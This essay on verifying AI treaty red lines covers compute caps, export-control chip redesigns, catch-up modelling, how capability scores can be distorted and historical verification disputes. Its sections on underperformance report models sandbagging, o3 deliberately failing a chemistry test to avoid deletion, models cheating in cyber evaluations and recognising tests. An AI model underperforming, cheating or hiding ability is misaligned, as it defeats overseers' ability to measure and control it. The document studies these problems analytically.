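In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a mid-sized model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1, and the student solved 72.6 per cent of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam. The same starting model solved 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation and the reuse of existing models could keep a capable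 model under a threshold. The teacher's origin also matters for a red line, because a rival could distil from a model that the threatening state's own companies sell to the public.

Using more computation when a model runs can improve its results without adding to the training count. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 5 per cent of its attempts and can check each attempt by running it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 99.4 per cent. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give two measured examples. A technique for combining many answers brought Qwen3-4B, a small open model, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by writing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text while working on each problem.

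Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the European threshold, a revoked American one and an emerging British code, and finds that none attaches any duty to the computation a model uses to answer questions. Ansari suggests that a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP might match one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> if it did enough work on each question, though this is an illustration and not a measurement. Somebody would have to pay for that extra computation each time. Barnett adds that if dangerous results require a great deal of extra computation, they may be possible only in large datacentres that inspectors already monitor.

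Goemans and colleagues also describe gains from tools and from what they call restricted assets. A government could give a model classified data on pathogens or details of software flaws it has kept secret, which no outside tester has. They cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. A state is better placed than any company to obtain these gains, which would not change a count of training operations.

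A developer can also split training between machines in different places. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 machines across three continents. Each machine had eight H100s, half the number that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. At the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per word fragment of training text, the training took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, six times the level at which the treaty requires approval. The treaty counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so a state that trained this way in secret would be breaking the agreement, whereas it could improve its algorithms without exceeding the compute cap.

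Splitting a run over time is closer to a loophole. The draft treaty applies its lower cap to "any post-training run", and its definitions don't say that successive runs on the same model count together. A laboratory with 16 unmonitored H100s could stop each run just short of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, start another from the result, and repeat this about 50 times in a year. It would then have put nearly 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP into an existing model, almost five times the cap, without having to report any of it. Inspectors would presumably treat this as one long run, and the treaty separately forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, but the laboratory could dispute that it had broken the rules. It would have less room to do so under California's count, which includes later modifications.

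### Whether a cap stops progress

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement built on a compute cap like the draft treaty's and says that the cap alone would not pause AI development. Even a cap below the amount of compute developers commonly use would let them improve their data and algorithms, so their models would keep getting better. Finke mainly examines how such an agreement should end, where gaming is also a problem. If governments promise to raise the cap once some safety condition is met, companies with money at stake will work to satisfy the condition regardless of its purpose.

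Scher and colleagues agree that a cap on compute is not enough, so their treaty also restricts research. They are uncomfortable with this but consider it unavoidable for three reasons. Steady gains in efficiency would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. Some gains also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to two years of typical progress. Finally, a completely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips. Barnett thinks some limits on research would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months, and considers efficiency gains almost impossible to reverse. A government cannot recall a better method once researchers have published it.

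There is, however, a serious argument that progress under a cap would be slower than historical rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured efficiency gain may result from larger training runs, because the most important inventions help more as runs grow. Epoch reports that in the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network, at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extending that trend to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000. Developers who moved to larger runs each year therefore got more out of inventions they already had, and a cap would end those gains.

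The experiments covered only small runs, so the figure for 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP extrapolates the trend by about five orders of magnitude. They also left out better data and most of what developers do after the initial training. Ho and colleagues made a more direct check in a side analysis for their capability index, comparing models from different dates that had about the same training compute. They found gains of between 0.1 and 1.6 points a year on the index's original scale, with a median of about 0.4. Ability therefore rose without more compute, but the rate was very uncertain.

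All this evidence comes from a world without a cap, where developers of small models could distil from larger ones and copy methods discovered in larger runs. If every country stopped at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, developers could still learn from the large models that already exist, but they would get no better ones to learn from. The historical rates are therefore probably too high for a universal cap that lasted many years. They are a better guide to a red line that binds only one rival, since that rival could keep learning from models trained elsewhere without a limit.

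### Chips built to the rule

American controls on chip exports show substitution happening step by step. The first version, in October 2022, required a licence for a chip that reached two limits at once. One was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The other was an interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 reached both, with 4,992 and exactly 600.

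Within about a month of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance as the A100 but a link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The rule left processing performance unrestricted on chips with slow enough links, so Nvidia only had to slow the link. In 2023 it did the same with its next generation. The H100 scores 15,840 on the processing scale, more than three times the limit, and the H800 kept that performance with a link slowed from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and worked around the remaining restriction by writing software to hide the delays from the slower link.

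In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped interconnect speed from the measure and made a processing performance of 4,800 enough on its own to require a licence. It also introduced performance density, the processing figure divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from avoiding the controls by selling many small, powerful chips. A lower tier of controls began at a performance of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a performance of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

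Nvidia's response, the H20, had a processing performance of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below both thresholds for the lower tier. Because the rule no longer counted interconnect speed, Nvidia restored it to the full 900 gigabytes a second. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100's.

| Chip | Processing performance | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | How it related to the rule |
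|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Reached both limits of 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | Below the 2022 interconnect limit |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | 3,350 | Above both limits of 2022 |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | 3,350 | Below the 2022 interconnect limit |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Below the 2023 performance limits |
| H200 | 15,840 | 900 | 4,800 | Eligible for a licence since January 2026 |

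Memory bandwidth matters because a language model has to read its parameters from memory for each new piece of text it produces. Reading a 70-gigabyte model takes at least 17.5 milliseconds on an H20 and about 21 on an H100. For a single user, the H20 could therefore produce text slightly faster than the H100, even though it performs less than a sixth as many operations a second. The H20 was poor for training large models but good for running them, which was becoming more valuable as developers learned to make models more capable by using more computation when running them.

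In April 2025 the United States required a licence for the H20 and for any chip with equivalent memory or interconnect bandwidth, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. A few months later the government allowed sales in return for a share of the revenue. A rule of January 2026 then let officials consider licences case by case for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both conditions, so China can buy it under licence. The rules now take memory into account, but they permit more than three times the processing performance at which they required a licence in 2022. This relaxation was a political choice, not a result of gaming. The November 2026 extension to chips that Chinese customers rent abroad did close a gap.

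Nvidia's case only partly resembles that of a rival evading a red line. Nvidia was an American company following its own government's rules, and it wanted sales, not strategic power for China. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly to help domestic chipmakers. Nvidia published its chips' specifications, so the Commerce Department knew what the company was selling and could change the rule without China's consent. Even under these favourable conditions, the department took a year to respond to the A800 and about 18 months to restrict the H20. A state watching a secretive rival would learn less and probably react more slowly. On the other hand, Nvidia risked only lost sales by designing so close to the limit. A government that might provoke an attack on its datacentres might leave a wider margin.

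### When capability is frozen and compute is not

A red line on a capability score, unlike a limit on computing power, lets countries keep adding chips. Suppose two countries stop improving their models but keep building datacentres. If computing power doubles every six months, each country has 16 times as much after two years and can run 16 times as many copies of the same model. A country that decides to break the agreement can also train a better model much sooner than it could have at the start.

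Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much sooner. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower progresses through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods. If the leader halts, the follower's own research continues, but there is less and less left to copy as the gap closes. With constant speeds, the time the follower needs to catch up is

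*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*.

*G* is the gap in capability, *δ* is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying, and *a* is the speed of its own research. A catch-up time of 12 months and an original lag of six months imply that *δ* is about 0.13 and *δG*/*a* is about 3.9, so the follower initially gets roughly four-fifths of its progress from copying.

During a pause that both sides honour, *G* stays the same and *a* grows. Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the follower's potential research speed doubles every year. After a one-year pause, the formula with 2*a* gives a catch-up time of about 8.2 months. After two years, with 4*a*, it gives 5.1 months. Gan's full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives slightly longer times.

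| Months into the pause | Computing power (start = 1) | Potential research speed (start = 1) | Follower's catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.4 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 8 | 2.8 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 16 | 4 | 5.74 |

The gap between the two countries' scores is the same on every date in the table. Suppose the treaty's drafters assumed that detecting a violation within a year is soon enough. If the follower begins a secret programme at month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met that standard, but the follower will have overtaken the leader more than a month before the discovery.

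Gan then asks how long both governments would keep paying for inspections. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster to make cheating unattractive, which costs more. In the main example, the necessary monitoring becomes more expensive than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, Gan's test case, envisages a five-year pause.

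These dates depend heavily on assumptions. The six-month lag and the initial 12 months are inputs taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and only the decline from 12 months to 5.74 is a result. The doubling of computing power every six months and the square-root relationship between computing power and research speed are also assumptions. Gan states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, which help determine the 18.9 months. Copying plays a large role because of the lag and catch-up time Gan chose, and nobody has measured that role.

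Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) provides a rough check on the growth of computing power. It reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the installed stock will eventually grow at about the same rate. With a doubling time of nine months, the simple formula gives a catch-up time of 7.1 months after two years, compared with 5.1 months under Gan's assumption, so the catch-up time falls more slowly but still by a large amount.

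Overtaking a paused leader may also matter less than it seems. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader during a 36-month pause, yet the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after restarting, because its research is much faster. Cheating is therefore dangerous in this model only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because it allows a disabling cyberattack. But if the follower has as much computing power as the leader and is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months if it starts cheating when the pause begins, and in 1.2 months if it starts two years later.

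## Influencing the test

A rival can improve its algorithms or run more copies of a permitted model, both of which leave the measurement accurate. It can also try to distort the measurement. It has some opportunity to do this with a count of chips or training operations, mainly by falsifying records, but much more with a capability score, because people make many choices before a test produces a number.

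### From the task list to the published score

Suppose two states agree that no model may solve more than half of a set of 200 hacking tasks. One state has a model that would solve 120 of them, or 60 per cent, if the state's testers brought out the model's full ability.

When the tasks are being chosen, the rival objects that 20 of them reveal too much about its own military networks, and both sides agree to drop them. The model would have solved 18 of those 20, so its best possible score is now 102 out of 180, or 56.7 per cent. Next, the testers set limits on time, tools and the number of attempts. To save money, they stop each attempt early, so the model solves ten fewer tasks and its score falls to 51.1 per cent. Finally, the graders reject four attacks that worked but broke a rule about how to report them. Nobody has falsified anything, and every decision had a respectable reason, but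 the model now complies with the agreement, with a score of 88 out of 180, or 48.9 per cent.

A dishonest rival can lower its score more quickly by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses, or by running the test several times and reporting only the lowest score. At each step, someone with the opposite aim could raise the score.

| Step | To raise the score | To lower the score |
|---|---|---|
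| Choosing the tasks | Favour the model's strong subjects, or train on the answers | Exclude the model's strong subjects |
| Submitting a model | Tune a special version for the test | Send a weaker version |
| Running the test | Allow plenty of time, tools and attempts | Allow few |
| Grading | Accept doubtful answers | Reject them |
| Publishing | Report the best of several results | Report the worst |

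The way testers run a model can greatly affect its score. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a team that spent two weeks improving the prompts, tools and agent software for a set of cyber tasks, and got better results from the same model. Testers who skipped that work would have reported a lower score in good faith, so deliberately weak elicitation is hard to tell apart from an honest disagreement about how much effort is enough.

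### Companies that want high scores

Much of the evidence that developers can move their scores comes from commercial competition, where they want high scores. On the website Chatbot Arena, users type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and companies advertise a high place on its leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed data from about two million of these contests and found that the site let a few companies test many unnamed variants of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images. The site also didn't guarantee that a model on the leaderboard was the one its developer offered to the public.

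To see how much this helps, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, a difference due to chance, and four models from other developers ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The identical copies' scores each had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. A company that submitted 27 identical copies could therefore expect the best to score about 20 points too high and the worst about 20 points too low, and a developer trying to stay below a red line would publish the worst.

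Popular developers also received far more of the site's data, with Google and OpenAI each getting about a fifth. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70 per cent Arena data, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the model improved little on other tasks. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the favoured companies and had its own models on the site. They disclosed this, and others could easily repeat their experiment with identical copies.

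Scores can also be wrong without anybody trying to influence them. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects, was for a time the standard test of AI programming. OpenAI, which had helped to create it, stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently. The audit found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems, mostly automatic tests that rejected correct solutions. These make up about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would probably not have scored much above 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

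Contamination, meaning that a model has seen test material during training, had the opposite effect and raised scores. OpenAI checked one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. The contamination may not have been deliberate, since the problems came from public code that developers commonly use for training. It could therefore push a model over a red line without any increase in ability. A developer trying to stay below the line could lower its model's score by removing every trace of the test from the training data, which good practice requires anyway.

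Models sometimes inflate their own scores. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model checked for cheating in cyber tests sometimes tried it, for example by searching the internet for a solution. Nobody told the models to cheat, and when staff asked about it afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time. To keep cheating out of its published results, the institute reads the test transcripts by hand, which takes time.

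### Underperformance on a developer's orders

A developer that wants a low score has an easier task than Meta did, but its model has to fail convincingly. The AI Security Institute worked with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic to test how well examiners can detect deliberate failure. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models. It trained two of them to sandbag, or hide some of their ability, during tests. The other three were honest but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

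In the first phase, the examiners could read transcripts, try different prompts and look at the models' internal activity. After up to 160 hours, they had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly judged all three honest ones to be sandbagging. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They identified the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, which is slightly worse than guessing.

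Training was much better at restoring ability than at identifying which models were sandbagging. A single correct example of how to do the test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so the examiners couldn't treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. This may matter less for a red line, because a state that wants to know what a rival's model can do has less need to know why the model did badly at first. However, the rival could reply that the extra training had created the ability.

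There are reasons to be cautious about this remedy. Taylor and colleagues used tasks with clear correct answers, and it is much harder to provide a good demonstration of a long, open-ended task, such as breaking into an unfamiliar network. Training on a different test from the one the model was failing did not work reliably. All the models came from one base model, and the team's method of making them underperform may be unusually easy to undo. However, the set-up closely resembles a state ordering its developers to fool inspectors, since the first team trained the models to deceive the second.

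Some attempts would be clumsier. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found that a small model told to do badly on a multiple-choice test chose the same two positions on the list for more than half its answers. An inspector could spot such a pattern without access to the model's internals. But a government with a competent laboratory would presumably check for obvious patterns before it let inspectors in. It would not need a leading model, since the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models several generations old can underperform subtly when told to.

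Access is likely to be the inspectors' main problem. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* concludes that methods relying only on a model's answers largely failed, while the promising ones need deeper access than outside testers often get. Time is also short, and even some testers dealing with companies that have agreed to cooperate told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they now get far less of it to study models before release.

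### Underperformance that the model chooses

A model might also hide its ability without being told to. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test with a note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that o3 worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

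The researchers designed the o3 experiment to see whether a model would deliberately underperform, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary tests. In 2025, the AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its own past tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, but the search could not have caught a model that underperformed without writing down its reasons. Still, a red line would make the o3 experiment more relevant, because a high score could then have serious consequences for the model and its developer, and the model might have read about them.

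A model that underperforms only in tests has to recognise them, and models have become good at this. O'Brien cites results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed its suspicion in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave Chinese models a test that places a model in fictional scenarios where something threatens its goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the models' recognition rate rose within months from almost nothing to nearly the American level. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) gives a figure of 60 per cent for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

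A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested influenced a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not give the size or direction of the effect.

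It is not obvious how knowing about a test will change a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts at a task, but in only 7 per cent when told in one sentence that it was in a benchmark. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that six models behaved less safely in OpenAI's tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a false explanation had the opposite effect to a true one.

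All three findings concern how models behave and provide little direct evidence of how far a capability score might fall. They do suggest that what a model believes about the purpose of a test affects how it responds. Both governments would have publicly announced the purpose of a red-line test, so that purpose would be hard to conceal from the model.

If a rival government orders its model to score too low, its officials know the model's true ability, and an informer or an intercepted message could reveal it. If the model decides by itself to score too low, the rival may sincerely report 148 for a model whose real level is 160, and both governments would then underestimate it. The rival's officials cannot leak what they don't know, and they may use the model more freely than they would if they knew its real level.

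This gives them a common interest in research on detection. A government that had never ordered its models to underperform would want to know if they were doing so anyway. One that had given such an order would be reluctant to share good detection methods, since inspectors could use them against it. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three ways to reduce the problem: making tests resemble real use, keeping information about tests out of the training data, and suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. A foreign inspector would need the rival's help with the second, because the developer controls the training data, and probably with the third, because suppressing awareness may require access to the model's internals.

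### China and the Doing Business ranking

States have tried to influence the organizations that score them before. From the early 2000s the World Bank published *Doing Business*, an annual ranking of countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments took the ranking seriously. Rwanda set up a unit to improve its position, and the Bank tied about $15 billion in loans to the index, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Data Manipulation Scandal*.

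In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale investigated changes to the data at the Bank's request. Its report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), describes how Chinese officials repeatedly complained during 2017 that China's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. The Bank was then negotiating a capital increase with its member states, including China. By October the team had finished the next edition, in which China fell to 85th because countries near it had improved more, and one of the team's leaders had approved it for printing.

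The Bank's management then looked for a way to raise China's position. Aides to the president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data. This would have put China 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected the idea for political reasons. Another idea was to count only the better of the two Chinese cities in the survey, but the same rule would have helped other countries too. In the end, a few of the team's leaders searched for entries where a "reasonable question" could justify a change, and altered three. China's score rose by less than a point, which moved it up seven places, back to 78th.

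Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship ‘doing business’ report after investigation* reports that Georgieva, who went on to lead the International Monetary Fund, said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role. She said she had asked staff to check the data and never to manipulate it. The official who oversaw the ranking also said her instruction was to verify China's figures without compromising the report. Two former chief economists of the Bank suggested the changes were legitimate matters of judgement.

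Two earlier internal reviews make that last defence hard to accept. As the Center for Global Development recounts, a management review in 2020 concluded that neither the ranking's method nor any new information justified the changes. The Bank's auditors interviewed 15 members of the team, nine of whom reported direct or indirect pressure to manipulate data. These reviews are stronger evidence that somebody manipulated the ranking than that Georgieva ordered it, and the investigators never claimed that she explicitly gave such an order. They also said that their findings did not imply improper conduct by Chinese officials. A government can complain openly, as many did about this ranking, and anxious managers may then change the results themselves.

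### A foreign institute or an international body as examiner

Although China wanted a better position in 2017 and a state under a red line would want a lower score, pressure could work in much the same way. The Bank's staff changed entries that experts could reasonably have disagreed about, rather than inventing a new number for China. A long AI test involves many similar judgment calls, and if the limit were 150, changing a few of them could lower a score from 151 to 149.

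The Bank was also vulnerable because it wanted something from the country it was ranking. An international AI inspectorate would depend on both states for money and, more importantly, for access. If it reported a score above the limit, it might trigger sabotage or war, and it might lose access to that state's future models. Its managers would have a much stronger reason than the Bank's to want a different result.

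A national institute run by the state that drew the line would have less reason to please the rival, but the rival would have little reason to trust it. The rival also would not want foreign testers to examine a military model closely, and the testers would not want to show their best hacking or virology tasks to a laboratory that could then train its model to fail them. Private tests and audits might ease these concerns, but someone would still have to run the secret tasks on the secret model.

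A second institute can rerun an AI test if it has the same tasks and the same model. Outsiders could not recalculate the *Doing Business* ranking because the Bank's staff combined the opinions of local experts, whose individual answers outsiders never saw. Rerunning an AI test would be a useful check on a corrupt or frightened examiner, but it would not help if the rival had submitted the wrong model to both institutes.

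### Hiding a model while using it

The simplest deception may be for a state to build two models and show inspectors only the weaker one. Even perfect methods for detecting sandbagging would find nothing, because the model would be as weak as its score suggested. Inspectors would have to establish that the state had no better model. If a state has a very large datacentre but submits only a mediocre model, it has to explain what its chips were used for. It could say that they were serving customers, which would often be true.

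A hidden model is only valuable if somebody uses it, and some uses are much easier to hide than others. A company could not sell the model to millions of people without revealing what it can do. Attacks on foreign networks leave traces, although the victim might attribute them to skilled human hackers. Accidents can also reveal ability. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test, and outsiders learned something about the models' hacking skill that they had not learned from any published score.

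AI research is probably the easiest use to conceal. The model would work inside the laboratory that built it, and the main product would be a better model, which the rival could also hide. Outsiders might eventually notice that the rival's public models were improving unusually fast. But automated AI research is also the ability that Hendrycks and others most want a red line to prevent, so the threatening state may have the least evidence about the use that matters most to it.

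Staff testimony is a better hope, because the number of people who know grows with the use of the model. The Doing Business case gives a very rough estimate of how often people come forward. Staff first reported irregularities internally in June 2020, according to the World Bank, 32 months after the changes of October 2017. If ten people knew about the changes, that is one report in about 27 person-years, or a chance of roughly 4 per cent a year for each person. People in a secret weapons programme would face far harsher punishment, so their rate is assumed here to be a tenth of this, 0.4 per cent. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one comes forward within a year is 18 per cent when 50 people know and 87 per cent when 500 do.

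A single case is not enough to estimate the rate precisely, and people in a closed programme influence each other. Even so, the calculation suggests that a state could keep a small research project secret for years but would struggle to hide a model that whole ministries relied on. Scientists and officials might also defect or talk carelessly, which would make secrecy harder than the calculation implies.

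But other people have to believe the testimony. In January 2018, less than three months after the Bank published the altered ranking, its chief economist, Paul Romer, told a newspaper that political motives had tainted the index. Georgieva denied it. Romer then said he had seen no sign of manipulated numbers, and resigned soon after. The Bank kept publishing the ranking for two more years, and WilmerHale's findings came out only in September 2021, almost four years after the changes.

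## Disputing what a score shows

Even if nobody hides a model or distorts the test, a rival whose model scores above the limit can accept the score but dispute what it shows. Suppose inspectors report a score of 153 against a limit of 150. The rival could object that the inspectors spent weeks building special software around the model that no ordinary user would have. It could say that the last few points came from geometry problems, which threaten nobody, or that the inspectors tested a research prototype and the model its ministries use scores 146. It could also point out that the red line applies to models a country "deploys", and that it has not deployed this one.

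Any of these objections might be true. Laboratories sometimes abandon prototypes, and a general score partly reflects skills with no military use, even though models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A rival with a real grievance would send much the same reply as one that was lying to gain three more months.

### Reasons to strike and reasons to wait

The state that drew the line has a stake in whether the rival's explanation is accepted. If the test has a standard error of 5 points and the testers had no earlier view of the model's level, a score of 153 means a 73 per cent chance that the true level is above 150. Let *S* be the loss from carrying out a strike and *D* the loss from ignoring a real violation. If a strike always works, it is worthwhile when the chance of a violation exceeds *S*/*D*. At 73 per cent, a government that thinks *S* is half of *D* would attack,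 while one that thinks *S* is nine-tenths of *D* would wait, because it needs a chance above 90 per cent. The test does not measure *S* or *D*, so officials who have already decided what they want can accept or reject the rival's explanation to suit that decision.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique of MAIM, gives an example of each error. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage a project that was only a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a new model design and respond too late. The essay also predicts that rivals will spread false information that understates their progress. A government that wants to strike could then dismiss even a true explanation as propaganda.

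Governments have also had reasons not to find a violation. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash, characteristic of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean south of Africa. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, and a confirmed test would have put President Carter under pressure to punish a friendly country. A White House panel concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not a nuclear explosion, although several intelligence analysts thought it was. Carter's published diary for February 1980 says American scientists increasingly believed that Israel had tested a bomb. The panel may have reached its view honestly, since the satellite was old and other evidence was mixed, but the uncertainty spared Carter a difficult decision.

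### The 150-kiloton limit

In the longest dispute over a numerical limit, one government accused another of violations that most outside experts could not find. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Both sides agreed on the unit, since a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, but each had to infer the other's yields from seismographs outside the other country's borders.

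The negotiators had foreseen the problem, so the treaty's protocol required each side to describe the geology of its test sites and disclose the yields of two past explosions from each distinct area. The other side could then use these data to calibrate its estimates. But the two sides would exchange the data only on ratification, and the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. In the meantime, both governments said they would respect the limit. They had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, so an accused government could claim that its breach was one of these.

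American analysts knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada and how large a seismic signal each had produced. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is hotter and absorbs more of the short-period waves that seismologists used to measure magnitude. A Soviet explosion therefore looked larger from a distance than an American one of the same yield.

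Published formulas show how much larger. In 1981 the seismologist John Murphy gave this relation between magnitude *m* and yield *Y*, in kilotons, for Nevada explosions in hard or wet rock:

*m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log<sub>10</sub> *Y*.

In 1992 Frode Ringdal, Peter Marshall and Ralph Alewine published one for Semipalatinsk:

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log<sub>10</sub> *Y*.

A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons, the legal limit, has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.082. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get log<sub>10</sub> *Y* = (6.082 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.669 and estimate the yield at about 467 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

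| True yield at Semipalatinsk (kilotons) | Magnitude | Yield by the Nevada formula (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 5.68 | 150 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 321 |
| 150 | 6.08 | 467 |

American agencies knew about the geology and corrected for it, but there was an argument over how much to subtract. For a 150-kiloton Soviet test, subtracting 0.2 from the magnitude gives an estimate of 264 kilotons, which would be a flagrant violation, while subtracting 0.4 gives the correct 150. The Soviet Union had not disclosed any calibration yields, so American officials could defend a small correction for years.

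In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. His administration repeated the charge in later reports and would not seek ratification without better ways to measure yields. It also opposed a complete ban on nuclear testing, and the charge of Soviet cheating on the existing limit gave it a convenient argument against a stricter one.

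Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and several colleagues disagreed. They used surface waves, which travel along the earth's crust and lose less energy in a hot mantle, and found that the largest Soviet tests were consistent with a limit of 150 kilotons. In 1986 the Central Intelligence Agency changed its method and lowered its estimates, by about a fifth according to press reports, but the administration did not immediately withdraw the accusation. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the spread in the estimated yields was about what measurement error would produce if the Soviet Union was complying.

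That year American and Soviet scientists monitored two explosions together, one in Nevada on 17 August and one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, each planned to be between 100 and 150 kilotons. They lowered a cable into the ground near each bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and they used the rate at which the cable shortened to work out the speed of the shock and then the yield. Seismographs also recorded the explosions from a distance. The Soviet explosion had a magnitude of about 6.0, which the Nevada formula converts to 370 kilotons and the Semipalatinsk formula to 117.

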